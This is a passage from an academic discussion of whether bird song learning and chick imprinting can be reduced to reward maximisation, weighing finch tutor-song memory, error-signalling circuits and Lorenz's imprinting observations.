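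Whether this counts as a reduction to reward depends on which part of the bird is the learner. If the learner is only the part that learns to sing, and the memory belongs to its environment, as Singh and colleagues would allow, then the learner receives only r. A history-dependent reward with access to everything the bird had heard, and its age at the time, could calculate m and supply the same r after every note. The two learners would then match at all four levels of equivalence. An environment reward could not do this for finches in general, because each tutor sings a different song.

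If the learner is the whole bird, the listening period does not reduce to reward. The bird stores the song without being rewarded for it, and r doesn't appear in the rule that changes m. No reward for singing could give the bird a memory of a song it had never heard, or stop that memory from changing when the neighbour sings. The history-dependent reward in the previous paragraph works only because it contains a second learner with its own critical period. The reward that simulated a biased animal had the same structure, and seemed a wasteful way to build such an animal. But a finch may be built this way, because the same innate rule works whatever its tutor sings.

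The reduction also requires that the memory of the tutor's song affect behaviour only through reward. Gong and colleagues propose that a single circuit both stores the song and detects errors, whereas most researchers have assumed these are separate processes. A single circuit would fit the reduction well, but if the finch also used the memory to recognise its tutor, a reward for singing could not serve that purpose.

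The error signal may also carry more information than a reward can. In the model of Gong and colleagues, different neurons respond to different errors, so their pattern of activity could indicate whether a note was too high or too low, which a single score for the note could not. If the finch's song system uses the whole pattern to choose a correction, the memory guides learning directly, as in the gaze-learning program of Ullman and colleagues. This remains uncertain, because the study of Bengalese finches suggests that dopamine may also help a bird choose how to correct an error.

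A chick's attachment may work similarly. If familiar objects become rewarding in themselves, as Hoffman's account of endorphins implies, the chick's early memory determines what it later finds rewarding. Species differ in how much their attachments depend on this memory. Lorenz found that newly hatched greylag geese would follow a human keeper but newly hatched curlews would not, and concluded that curlews are born with a picture of the right companion, while geese acquire theirs from experience.
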